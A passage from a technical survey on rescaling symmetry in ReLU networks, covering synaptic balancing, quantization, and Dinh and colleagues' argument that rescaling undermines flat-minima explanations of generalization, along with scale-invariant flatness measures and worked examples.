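where $p_j$ is the fraction of time that neuron $j$ is active. Rescaling never switches a neuron on or off, so $p_j$ is the same for every copy. As a function of the logarithms of the factors $c_i$, the sensitivity is a sum of exponentials and therefore convex. It has no local minima other than the global one, so moving downhill along the orbit cannot get stuck.

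Two neurons that are always active and connect to each other with weights 4 and 0.25 contribute $16+0.0625=16.0625$ to $S$. Rescaling can change the weights but not their product, which is 1, so the sum is smallest when both weights are 1, where it equals 2. If the connection with weight 0.25 is missing, the sum after rescaling is $16(c_1/c_2)^2$, which can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

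In larger networks too, a best copy exists if the network is strongly connected, meaning that signals can travel from any neuron to any other. An appendix to the earlier preprint, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021), proves that this is also necessary, except that if a network falls into separate parts, the condition applies to each part. Purely feedforward networks do not meet the condition.

Synaptic balancing is gradient descent on $S$ along the orbit. Each connection has a cost $p_jJ_{ij}^2$. Each neuron subtracts the total cost of its outgoing connections from the total cost of its incoming ones. If the difference is positive, its incoming weights shrink and its outgoing weights grow in the same proportion. If it is negative, the reverse happens. The process stops when the incoming and outgoing costs match at every neuron. It needs no information about the task, and in a strongly connected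 network it converges to the best copy exponentially fast.

Stock and colleagues tested this on networks of 256 ReLU neurons trained to add up over time whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. They then balanced each trained network and added Gaussian noise to the neurons' activity. Without noise, the original and balanced networks performed identically. As the noise grew, both got worse, but the original network's loss rose faster in every pair shown.

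This is a fairly demanding comparison, because the original networks were not badly scaled to begin with. Stock and colleagues had trained them with a penalty on the squared recurrent weights. Like weight decay, this penalty pushes each neuron's squared incoming and outgoing weights towards equality, but without the factor $p_j$. The further gain from rescaling came from taking the neurons' activity into account.

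Scaling up every neuron's activity by the same factor doesn't change $S$, but it shrinks the output weights, so less of the noise in the activity reaches the output. Stock and colleagues treat this scaling as a separate problem, since it also makes the activity more sensitive to noise in the input.

The rule is also a proposed model of how brains adjust connections. It predicts that when one connection into a neuron gets stronger, the neuron's other incoming connections weaken and its outgoing connections strengthen. Earlier experiments had found the first effect, but the researchers who proposed the rule knew of none that had looked for the second.

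### Rounding weights to few bits

People often make large networks less expensive to run by quantizing them, which means storing each weight with only a few bits. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values, and the rounding errors act like noise whose size depends on the spacing. When the weights in a layer share one spacing, the largest weight usually sets it. With 8 bits, the spacing is typically the largest weight divided by 127. *Quantization Range Estimation for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a few large weights can therefore make many smaller ones round to the same value.

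Rescaling individual neurons affects the result of rounding, but rescaling a whole layer by one factor doesn't, because the spacing between rounded values changes by the same factor. For example, two neurons can each compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one with weights $(w,a)=(10,\,0.1)$ and the other with $(0.1,\,10)$. Their outputs sum to 2 at $x=1$. The largest weight in each layer is 10. The next table shows the output after rounding.

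| Bits per weight | Neurons $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ | Both neurons rescaled to $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 2 |

At 4 and 6 bits, both weights of 0.1 round to zero, which disconnects both neurons. After rescaling, every weight equals the largest one, so rounding changes nothing. Real layers have weights of many sizes, so rescaling reduces the rounding error but doesn't eliminate it.

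Giving each neuron its own spacing for its incoming weights only partly solves the problem, because each neuron in the next layer still uses one spacing for weights that come from different neurons. With per-neuron spacing, 8-bit rounding in the example would give 1.79.

Cross-layer equalization, a 2019 method, applies this idea to trained ReLU networks. It rescales each neuron so that its largest incoming and largest outgoing weights have the same size. If their sizes are $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$, it multiplies the incoming weights by $\sqrt{r_{\text{out}}/r_{\text{in}}}$ and divides the outgoing weights by the same factor, so both sizes become $\sqrt{r_{\text{in}}r_{\text{out}}}$. In the example, both neurons become $(1,1)$.

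Many current methods round the activations as well as the weights, which adds a trade-off. *MACaQ* (2026) multiplies each activation channel (the activations of one neuron) by a factor $t$ before rounding and divides the weights that read it by $t$. The factors cancel in exact arithmetic, so this works with any activation function. ReLU's homogeneity is needed only to move the factor back into the previous layer's weights. The method uses

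$$t=\frac{s^{\alpha}}{m^{1-\alpha}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights that read the channel, $m$ is the typical size of its activations, and $\alpha=0.75$. After the change, the weights have standard deviation $(sm)^{0.25}$ and the activations have typical size $(sm)^{0.75}$.

If $sm$ is 1 for one channel and 16 for another, the weights then differ by a factor of 2 between the channels and the activations by a factor of 8. No choice of $t$ can make both equal across the channels, because rescaling leaves $sm$ unchanged. Setting $\alpha$ above 0.5 evens out the weights more than the activations. *Joint Activation and Weight Quantization for Learned Image Compression* (2026) similarly describes its own balancing step as moving the difficulty of rounding between weights and activations without eliminating it.

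Rescaling can still help by moving the difficulty of rounding between weights and their inputs when one tolerates it better. *DBellQuant* (2025) reduces the weights of language models to a single bit, which makes small weights much larger. Before rounding, it scales up the small weights and scales down their inputs, so the remaining errors affect the output less. In the paper's worked example, this brings the rounded output closer to the exact one.

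*ShiftQAT* (2026), a method for image networks on small fixed-function chips, uses homogeneity to avoid correcting the scale of activations at every layer. Rounded activations normally have to be multiplied by a scale to recover their true size. The method instead passes each layer's scale through the activation function and into the next layer, so the chip corrects the scale only once, at the network's output. It excludes sigmoid and tanh because they are not homogeneous.

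Some methods go beyond rescaling and rotate the weights and activations before rounding. *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization* (2026) explains that a rotation can spread the variance more evenly over the coordinates. A single large weight among 64 can become 64 weights that are each 8 times smaller, and the spacing between rounding levels shrinks with them. The rotation helps because rounding acts on each coordinate separately, but it wouldn't help against Gaussian noise of equal variance.

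## The argument that rescaling undermines flat minima

Rescaled copies of a network compute the same function but differ in flatness, because noise of a fixed size harms some copies far more than others. This is a problem for a popular explanation of why neural networks generalize, or do well on data outside the training set. The explanation holds that training tends to find flat minima and that these generalize better than sharp ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used rescaling to show in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the claim fails for most measures of flatness unless further conditions are added.

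### The flat-minima hypothesis

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Flat Minima* (1997) that networks at flat minima generalize better. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant, and designed an algorithm to search for one. Their argument draws on minimum description length, the principle that a model that takes fewer bits to write down is simpler and overfits less.

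The weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to store because they can be rounded more coarsely. Suppose the loss rises by $\tfrac12h\delta^2$ when one weight moves a distance $\delta$ from the minimum. To keep the rise below $\epsilon$, we must store the weight to within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$. Quadrupling the curvature $h$ halves this tolerance, so the weight needs one more bit.

The idea became popular again with Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches of 10% of the training data, five times each. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss and computed

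$$100\times\frac{\max L-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}.$$

The box let each weight $\theta_i$ move by up to $0.001\,(|\theta_i|+1)$. A second version searched only a random 100-dimensional subspace of weight space. The table gives the small-batch value before the large-batch one.

| Network and data | Test accuracy (%) | Sharpness, all directions | Sharpness, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.2 / 205 | 0.1 / 9.2 |
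| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0 / 59.5 | 1.4 / 311 | 0.3 / 23.6 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 28.6 / 707 | 2.2 / 137 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 / 87.3 | 8.7 / 925 | 1.0 / 25.1 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 / 46.5 | 29.9 / 259 | 17.0 / 236 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 / 57.8 | 12.8 / 422 | 6.1 / 73.0 |

In all six cases the large-batch networks were sharper and did worse on test data, although both kinds fitted the training data almost equally well.

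### How rescaling changes each measure

Dinh and colleagues mostly consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. They multiply the first weight matrix by $c$ and divide the second by $c$. In the one-neuron network with loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$, this moves the weights along the hyperbola $wa=1$, where every point is a minimum with zero loss.

One measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither weight matrix is entirely zero.

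The proof starts with a small box around the minimum, inside which the loss stays within $\epsilon$. Rescaling moves the box elsewhere in weight space without changing the loss of any network in it. If the two rescaled matrices have $n_1$ and $n_2$ weights, this multiplies the box's volume by $c^{\,n_1-n_2}$. When $n_1$ and $n_2$ differ, a suitable $c$ makes the box as large as we like. When they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough $c$ moves the box so that it no longer overlaps its old position. Repeating this step gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, and continuous rescaling connects them all.

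In the one-neuron network, the square of side 0.08 around $(1,1)$ contains slopes from 0.92 to 1.08. Doubling $w$ and halving $a$ turns it into a rectangle around $(2,\,0.5)$ with the same slopes and the same area, 0.0064. Another doubling gives a rectangle around $(4,\,0.25)$, and so on. These rectangles don't overlap, so their total area is infinite. In wide networks, the two layers have different numbers of weights ($n_1\neq n_2$), so rescaling also changes the volume of each box. With 784 inputs, 4,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, scaling the first layer up by 0.1% and the second down to match multiplies the volume by about $10^{1344}$. If flatness is measured by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, every minimum is infinitely flat, so the measure cannot distinguish minima that generalize from those that don't.

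**Curvature.** Rescaling divides the Hessian's diagonal entries for the first matrix by $c^2$ and multiplies those for the second by $c^2$. At a minimum the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so unless it is zero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ belongs to the first matrix, a small enough $c$ makes $\gamma/c^2$ as large as we like. If it belongs to the second, a large enough $c$ makes $\gamma c^2$ as large as we like. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit, as does the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues).

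Every network that generalizes well therefore has an equivalent copy that is sharper than any given network that generalizes badly.

In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions steep at once, so it also undermines a definition of flatness that allows a few steep directions, as in a narrow valley with a long flat floor. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest weight matrix has $n_{\min}$ weights, some rescaling pushes at least $r-n_{\min}$ eigenvalues above any chosen bound. The rescaling shrinks every matrix except the smallest by a factor $\beta$ and enlarges the smallest to compensate. Curvature grows by $\beta^2$ along all the weights that shrank, and only directions within the smallest matrix can avoid this growth.

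This result is weaker for very wide networks. The MNIST network with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons and no biases has 19 million weights, with 40,000 in its smallest matrix. For squared error on 60,000 images with 10 outputs, the Hessian at a perfect fit has rank at most 600,000. If it reaches that rank, rescaling can make 560,000 eigenvalues huge, but these are only 3% of the total. Most of the others are zero, and rescaling cannot change that because it preserves the Hessian's rank. Dinh and colleagues conjecture that a majority of eigenvalues could become large in thin, deep networks.

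Keskar's measure is based on the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues use a ball of radius $\epsilon$ and rescale the first matrix until its length is exactly $\epsilon$. The ball then contains a point where the first matrix is zero. At that point the network outputs the same constant for every input, so the highest loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant output.

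On ten equally common classes, the best constant output has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10\approx2.3$. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, a rise to this loss corresponds to a sharpness of 230 on Keskar's scale. The large-batch networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 scored 205, 707 and 925 without deliberate rescaling.

The next table applies these measures to three copies of the one-neuron network.

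| Measure | $(1,\,1)$ | $(10,\,0.1)$ | $(0.001,\,1000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the low-loss region | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Highest loss within distance 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

Dinh and colleagues could not show the same problem for sharpness in a random subspace. Their proof relies on the exact direction that shrinks the first matrix to zero, and 100 random directions almost never combine to give it. But a more extreme rescaling seems to undermine this measure too. At $(w,a)=(10^{-6},10^{6})$, a move of length 0.001 in a direction 60 degrees from the $w$ axis changes $w$ by 0.0005 and the output by 500. In a large network, nearly every random direction also changes the first matrix a little, and increasing the outgoing weights amplifies that change without limit.

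### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling takes a network to a different point in the same weight space. Dinh and colleagues also consider leaving the network alone and describing its weights in different coordinates. If $\theta=g(\eta)$, the Hessian at a minimum becomes

$$H_\eta=\nabla g^{\top}H\,\nabla g.$$

For example, storing ten times each weight, $\eta=10\,\theta$, divides all curvature by 100.

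Coordinate changes can also act on one minimum at a time. Dinh and colleagues construct a map that stretches space inside a ball around one minimum and leaves everything outside unchanged. If it expands the inner part of the ball by a factor of 5, the curvature at that minimum falls by a factor of 25, while the curvature at all other minima stays the same. With a finite number of minima, such maps can put them in any order of sharpness without affecting how the networks generalize.

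Some practical methods do change the coordinates. Weight normalization writes a neuron's incoming weights as $w=s\,v/\lVert v\rVert$ and trains $s$ and $v$. As with the weights before a normalization layer, the length of $v$ doesn't affect the network's output, so the loss as a function of $v$ is flatter when $v$ is longer.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proves that a linear change of coordinates can give the Hessian's trace any value while preserving each eigenvalue's share of it, and proposes measuring flatness from those shares. But neuron rescaling can change the shares, much as it distorted the path kernel of the neuron with a bias.

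Dinh and colleagues add that judging a function's simplicity by its sensitivity to small changes in its inputs, rather than its weights, does not avoid the problem, because that sensitivity depends on how one represents the input. Standardizing the pixels of an image, for instance, changes the size of the gradient at every point.

### What the theorems rule out

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, but flatness in the ordinary sense, with distance measured equally for every weight, also depends on which weights represent that function. So it is false that all flat minima generalize better than all sharp ones.

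The theorems are about which weight settings exist, so they don't imply that flatness and generalization are uncorrelated among the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have observed a correlation between the two. Training does not reach extreme rescalings at random. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled a network partway through training, the added sharpness soon disappeared.

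Even so, moderate differences in scale can distort a real comparison. Keskar's networks used batch normalization, so multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive number did not change the network's output, and the curvature of the loss along those weights fell with the square of their length. The small-batch networks ended 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as the large-batch ones. If their weights were longer as a result, some of their flatness came from length alone. Comparing the networks after setting every hidden neuron's incoming weights to the same length would show how much.

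Flatness can also fail to predict generalization for reasons unrelated to rescaling. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured the low-loss region around each one using the loss on the same small dataset. Networks trained on more images also fitted the small dataset and did much better on test images, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their low-loss regions were smaller than those around networks trained on the small dataset alone. They measured each region along 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the network's weights, which should remove most of the influence of layer scale.

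In the same study, networks that also trained on wrongly labelled images had smaller low-loss regions and generalized badly, as the hypothesis predicts. So whether networks with larger low-loss regions generalized better or worse depended on how the researchers produced the minima. Fan and colleagues suggest that most sharp minima generalize badly and a few generalize very well, but that training on little data rarely finds those few because they occupy so little volume.

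### No copy is arbitrarily flat

Rescaling can increase the trace of the Hessian without limit but cannot reduce it to zero. If the two weight matrices contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, rescaling by $c$ gives

$$\frac{T_1}{c^2}+T_2c^2\;\geq\;2\sqrt{T_1T_2}.$$

The one-neuron network with slope $s$ has trace $a^2+w^2$, which is at least $2s$. The copies of the slope-2 network can be arbitrarily sharp, but their trace is always at least 4.

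Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Minimum sharpness*, extended this to any depth. For a network with $D$ weight matrices and no biases, the smallest trace over all layer rescalings is

$$D\,\big(T_1T_2\cdots T_D\big)^{1/D}.$$

This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, because the layer factors multiply to 1. Giving each neuron its own factor can lower the trace further, but not to zero unless some part of the network does not affect the loss.

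Any good minimum therefore has arbitrarily sharp copies, but a bad minimum may have no copy as flat as the flattest good one. Dinh's argument thus does not rule out a narrower hypothesis, that the flattest minima generalize. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) tests this hypothesis mathematically for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the labels depend on only a few directions of the input. The paper compares interpolators, networks that fit every training example exactly.

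For ReLU neurons with incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weight $a_j$, the smallest trace over all neuron rescalings is about

$$\sqrt d\,\sum_j|a_j|.$$

With half the squared error as the loss, rescaling neuron $j$ by $c$ makes its contribution $\tfrac12(c^2+a_j^2d/c^2)$, which has minimum $|a_j|\sqrt d$. Minimizing over $c$ removes the effect of rescaling, and flatness then amounts to small outgoing weights.

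Vardhan and colleagues then study bad interpolators whose neurons point in directions almost unrelated to those that determine the labels. Such neurons can fit the labels only with large outgoing weights. For ReLU networks trained on $n$ examples, even the flattest copy of such a network has a trace larger than the lower bound for all interpolators by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. The lower bound is attainable when the labels have no noise and come from neurons of the same kind as the network's.

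This excludes one class of bad interpolators, but others might still be among the flattest. Another theorem shows that all the flattest interpolators generalize if the network can almost reproduce the true labelling rule with small weights and the labels contain very little noise. The theorem requires at least twice as many neurons as examples, and the standard deviation of the noise must then fall faster than $1/n$.

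The result also depends on the data. Other researchers have constructed problems with inputs restricted to 0 and 1, or to $-1$ and 1, where some of the flattest solutions generalize badly. Vardhan and colleagues' simulations with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 neurons mostly agreed with the theory. The flattest solution generalized for every activation when the labels came from five directions, and for every activation except ReLU when they came from one.

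### Transforming the prior along with the weights

Dinh and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the Bayesian arguments for flat minima. Those arguments rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike flatness, the KL divergence doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reply along these lines. A prior is a probability distribution over weights that one chooses before seeing any data. The evidence is the average probability that networks drawn from the prior assign to the training labels. Near a minimum, the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss as quadratic, gives

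$$\log(\text{evidence})\approx-C-\tfrac12\sum_i\ln\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda},$$

where $C$ is the loss with the weight-decay penalty included, $\lambda_i$ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, which sets the width of the prior. Sharp minima have lower evidence. Smith and Le argue that anyone who rescales the weights must rescale $\lambda$ as well, or the model changes. The ratios $\lambda_i/\lambda$ then stay the same.

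This works for a change of coordinates. If we store every weight multiplied by 10, both the curvature and $\lambda$ fall by a factor of 100.

Smith and Le's account doesn't settle the case of two rescaled copies. The networks at $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$ are points in the same weight space with the same prior, so there is no reason to give the second a different $\lambda$. The exact evidence is the same for both copies, but only because it averages over all of weight space and gives a single number for the whole model, so it cannot rank minima. They tested their account on logistic regression, where evidence tracked test loss well, but that model has no hidden neurons to rescale.

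Prior probability can still rank functions. If $w$ and $a$ have independent standard normal priors, a random one-neuron network has a slope within 0.1 of 1 with probability about 1.3%, and within 0.1 of 2 with probability about 0.4%. Each probability is the total prior mass of the region around a hyperbola, which has infinite area but little prior mass in its distant parts. These probabilities measure how common a function is under the prior, not the flatness of any single minimum.

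The Laplace approximation at a single point depends on which rescaled copy of the network that point represents, as Smith and Le note. Pal and Rai (2026, *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*) calculate the approximation for the one-neuron network, choosing $\lambda$ to maximize the approximate evidence. With a single example at $x=1$ and noise variance 1, their formula gives $\lambda=0.41$ at $(1,1)$ and $\lambda=0.010$ at $(10,\,0.1)$. Even with these values, the approximate evidence is about 45 times lower for the second copy, although both copies make the same predictions.

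Pal and Rai prove that the approximate evidence is the same for every rescaled copy of a network if the prior's precision matrix transforms in the same way as the Hessian. Their method moves each trained network to a standard copy with a chosen balance between incoming and outgoing weights, and places an ordinary Gaussian prior there. But the prior in the original weights then depends on where training ended. Pal and Rai must also choose the standard copy, which they do with a number $\gamma$ selected by maximizing the evidence.

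PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average test error of a network with random noise in its weights, provide a related reply. Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), explains that such a bound depends on the KL divergence between the noisy weights and the prior as well as on the expected sharpness. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore argue that sharpness cannot ensure generalization by itself and must be combined with the size of the weights.

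Suppose the prior on the one-neuron network's weights is Gaussian around zero with standard deviation 0.1, and the noise has the same standard deviation. At $(1,1)$ the KL divergence is 100. At $(10,\,0.1)$, noise of standard deviation 1 on the incoming weight and 0.01 on the outgoing one has the same effect on the function as the original noise at $(1,1)$. The divergence there is still 100 if we rescale the prior in the same way, but about 5,050 if we keep the original prior.

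The prior in PAC-Bayes must not depend on the training data, so we can't rescale it to suit the copy that training produced. We can rescale the network instead. The two noisy networks have the same distribution of functions, so the guarantee at $(1,1)$ also covers the copy at $(10,\,0.1)$. A bound computed at any copy therefore holds for the whole orbit, and the practical difficulty is finding the copy that gives the smallest bound. Early PAC-Bayes accounts of flatness did not take this step, and *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) points out that they could not remove the dependence on scale.

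### Fixing a metric on weight space

A metric assigns a length to every small move in weight space. It gives each point a matrix $G$, and a small move $v$ from that point has squared length $v^{\top}Gv$. Ordinary distance corresponds to $G=I$. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that flatness appears to depend on coordinates only because people forget the metric.

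A change of coordinates with Jacobian $J$ turns $H$ into $J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}$ at a minimum and $G$ into $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$. The product $G^{-1}H$ then becomes

$$J\,(G^{-1}H)\,J^{-1},$$

which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as before. If we store each weight multiplied by 10, the curvature falls by a factor of 100, but so does $G$, and the ratio stays the same. This holds for any metric, so it answers Dinh's point about arbitrary coordinates.

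Kristiadi and colleagues show, on a trained network, that ignoring the metric changes the approximate log evidence. It was $-212.7$ in the ordinary weights. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization and repeated the calculation without transforming the metric, they got $-227.1$. The loss term was $-143.4$ both times.

However, the argument does not remove the effect of rescaling, because rescaling moves to another network in the same coordinates, whereas a coordinate change only describes the same network differently. With ordinary distance, $G=I$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, so the largest eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ is still 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Kristiadi and colleagues draw the same distinction and leave symmetries to future work.

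For flatness to be equal on all rescaled copies, the metric itself must respect the symmetry:

$$G(g\theta)=g^{-\top}G(\theta)\,g^{-1}.$$

Reordering neurons preserves ordinary distance because it is an orthogonal transformation, but rescaling layers does not. Both preserve the metric $G=\mathrm{diag}(1/\theta_i^2)$, which measures the change in each weight relative to the weight's size. The trace of $G^{-1}H$ is 2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

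Another candidate metric measures a move in weight space by how much it changes the network's outputs. Moves along a rescaling orbit leave the outputs unchanged, so they would have length zero, which a proper metric doesn't allow. Practitioners often fix this by adding a small multiple of the identity to the metric's matrix, which is called damping. The added term stays the same when the weights are rescaled, so the measured lengths again depend partly on which rescaled copy of the network is used.

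Different metrics can rank the same minima differently, even when each ranking is independent of coordinates. For example, the slope-1 network at $(10,\,0.1)$ and the slope-2 network at $(1.41,\,1.41)$ each have zero loss on their own targets. Under ordinary distance their traces are 100.01 and 4, so the slope-2 network looks flatter. Under the relative metric the traces are 2 and 8, so the slope-1 network looks flatter. A claim that flat minima generalize therefore needs a reason, beyond invariance, for the metric it uses.

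## Flatness measures built to ignore rescaling

Researchers answered Dinh and colleagues' objection by building measures of flatness that take the same value on every rescaled copy of a network. These measures predicted generalization well in some tests on small image classifiers. They failed to do so in a large 2023 comparison that included transformers, and later evidence is mixed.

### Multiplying curvature by squared weight size

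Rescaling a layer by $c$ multiplies the squared length of its weights by $c^2$ and divides the curvature along them by $c^2$, so the product of the two stays the same. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure the flatness of layer $l$ by

$$\kappa_l=\lVert w_l\rVert^2\,\operatorname{tr}(H_l),$$

where $w_l$ holds the layer's weights and $H_l$ is the Hessian with respect to those weights alone. Small values mean flat. In the one-neuron network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$, with $x=1$ and half the squared error as the loss, the incoming weight has curvature $a^2$ at a minimum. The measure is then $w^2a^2$, which is 1 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$.

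Petzka and her co-authors trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of initialization and four batch sizes, nine times each. The measure $\kappa_l$ for the last hidden layer had a correlation of 0.91 with the generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss. Rescaling the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25 left this correlation unchanged, but the Hessian without the weight factor hardly correlated with the gap any more.

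The product $\kappa$ is invariant when all neurons in a layer share one rescaling factor, but not when each neuron has its own. Suppose two hidden neurons each have incoming and outgoing weights $(1,1)$. For the incoming weights, the squared length and the trace are both 2, so $\kappa=4$. Rescaling the first neuron to $(10,\,0.1)$ changes the squared length to 101 and the trace to 1.01, so $\kappa$ rises to about 102.

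Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, replaced the product with a sum over pairs of neurons in the layer:

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}(w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\operatorname{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Here $w_s$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to one weight of $s$ and one weight of $s'$. If the two neurons have factors $c_s$ and $c_{s'}$, rescaling multiplies the dot product by $c_sc_{s'}$ and divides the trace by the same number. In the example, the sum is 4 before and after rescaling.

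This measure, called relative flatness, still changes when one rescales the neurons that feed the layer. For the outgoing weights in the example it goes from 4 to 102. The remedy is to divide each hidden activation by its spread over the training data and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number before measuring. (The theorem in the paper uses the variance as the spread. Rescaling a neuron by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$, so only the standard deviation cancels the factor.)

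Relative flatness also has a justification beyond invariance. Let $\phi$ be the vector of features, the numbers that enter the layer. For any matrix $A$,

$$(w+wA)\,\phi=w\,(\phi+A\phi),$$

so changing the weights in proportion to their size has the same effect on the output as changing the features in proportion to theirs. If the loss hardly rises under proportional weight changes, it hardly rises when the features shift slightly. Averaged over rotations $A$ scaled down by a small $\delta$, the rise is about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$ for $m$ features.

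To connect this to generalization, Petzka and colleagues need two conditions on the data. The training examples must represent the whole distribution, so that new inputs have features near those of some training example. The correct label must also stay the same near each training example's features. They tested the label condition on synthetic two-class data, with 100 datasets of 500 examples at each of several distances between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap weakened as the classes moved closer together and disappeared once nearby points no longer shared a label.

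Across 110 minima of LeNet5 trained on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the Hessian trace, the weight norm, a PAC-Bayes measure and the Fisher–Rao norm did. The Fisher–Rao norm had the weakest correlation of the five, although it is also invariant under rescaling.

### Adaptive sharpness

Instead of multiplying the curvature by a weight size, one can let the neighbourhood grow with the weights. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

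$$\max_{\lVert\varepsilon/|\theta|\rVert_p\le\rho}L(\theta+\varepsilon)-L(\theta),$$

where the division is entry by entry, so each weight may move in proportion to its own size. Rescaling multiplies each weight and its permitted moves by the same factor. As with proportional noise, every network in the neighbourhood of the rescaled copy is therefore a rescaled copy of a network in the original neighbourhood, and the highest loss is the same in both. In the one-neuron network, a circle around $(1,1)$ becomes an ellipse around $(3,\,1/3)$ that is three times as wide and a third as tall. With $\rho=0.1$ and $p=2$, the highest loss is 0.011 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Within an ordinary ball of radius 0.1, it is 0.011 at the first point and 0.50 at the second.

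For small $\rho$, adaptive sharpness reduces to curvature times squared weight size again. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that the average rise in loss under random proportional moves is about

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2H_{ii}$$

at any point, minimum or not. The sum is the trace of the Hessian under the relative metric of the previous section.

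Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every $|\theta_i|$ for numerical stability, so the invariance is only approximate. A weight much smaller than the constant gets a neighbourhood of fixed size, as in Keskar's box, where the constant was 1. The generalization bound they prove for adaptive sharpness also contains $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which rescaling changes.

They compared ordinary and adaptive sharpness on networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout rates. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$ between each measure and the generalization gap for $p=2$. $\tau$ is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the larger gap, $-1$ if it always has the smaller one, and about 0 if there is no relation.

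| Comparison | Ordinary sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| All networks | 0.174 | 0.636 |
| Only batch size differs | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Only learning rate differs | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Only weight decay differs | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Only dropout differs | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Correcting for scale greatly improves the correlation for weight decay, which acts directly on the size of the weights. Networks trained with different weight decay differ in scale, and perturbations within a ball of fixed radius disturb those with small weights more. The correction barely matters for batch size or learning rate, and it makes the correlation slightly worse for dropout.

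### Curvature in path coordinates

Any quantity computed only from values that rescaling doesn't change is itself unchanged by rescaling. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Yi, Meng and colleagues, 2019) uses the basis paths of G-SGD, which are the $m-H$ products of weights that determine the function of a network with $m$ weights and $H$ hidden neurons. The paper treats the loss as a function of these products and measures its flatness with respect to them, using the trace of the Hessian, the highest loss in a ball or the average loss under noise.

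In the one-neuron network, the only path product is $v=aw$. The loss is $\tfrac12(v-s)^2$ for target slope $s$, so its curvature with respect to $v$ is 1 for every rescaled copy and every slope.

In larger networks the result depends on the choice of basis. For the neuron with two inputs and two outputs from the description of G-SGD, let $p_{ij}$ be the product along the path from input $i$ to output $j$, so that $p_{22}=p_{12}\,p_{21}/p_{11}$. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the loss is the squared error of the second output. If the first input is 0 and the second is 1, that output equals $p_{22}$. The trace of the Hessian is 1 if $p_{22}$ belongs to the basis. If the basis consists of the other three products, the gradient of the output is $(-1,1,1)$ and the trace is 3.

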